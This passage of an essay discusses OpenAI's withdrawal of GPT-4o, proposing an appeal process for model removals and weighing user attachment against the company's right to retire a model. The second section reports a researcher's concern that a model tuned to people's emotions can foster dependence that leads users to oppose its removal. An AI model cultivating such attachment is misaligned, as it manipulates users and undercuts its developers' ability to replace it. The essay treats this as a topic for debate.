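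In August 2025, users could appeal only by complaining in public. This worked, but it favoured people with time, followers and strong feelings, and it rewarded users for being as upset as possible. A better procedure would start when OpenAI announces a removal. Users would have a few weeks to submit objections. Someone outside the product team, with the power to delay the removal, would read a sample and publish an answer to the main points before the model was removed. OpenAI could still remove the model, but it would first have to hear from people who don't post on X.

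### Attachment as a reason to keep a model

Many of the protesters argued that OpenAI shouldn't take GPT-4o away because they loved it. On its own, this argument would let any company protect a harmful product from withdrawal by making people dependent on it. Attachment also isn't evidence of benefit, since people in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues could grow more attached to a chatbot while liking it less. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher who treated the attachment itself as a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

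That worry has some merit, but it is a dangerous way to answer people. If protest counts as a symptom, the more strongly users object, the less the company has to listen. People also become attached to good things, such as friends, pubs and old cars. The protest shows that GPT-4o mattered to these users, but not whether it was good for them. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to study how they were doing before and after they lost it, and it has published no such study.

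Users' attachment to a model matters more to how a company should remove it than to whether it may. A doctor may be right to take a patient off a habit-forming drug after a year, but should still reduce the dose gradually, partly because the prescription caused the dependence. OpenAI made GPT-4o warm, made it the default for more than a year and brought it back for people who said they couldn't do without it. It had the right to stop offering the model eventually, but two weeks' notice was too short for people it had encouraged to rely on it.
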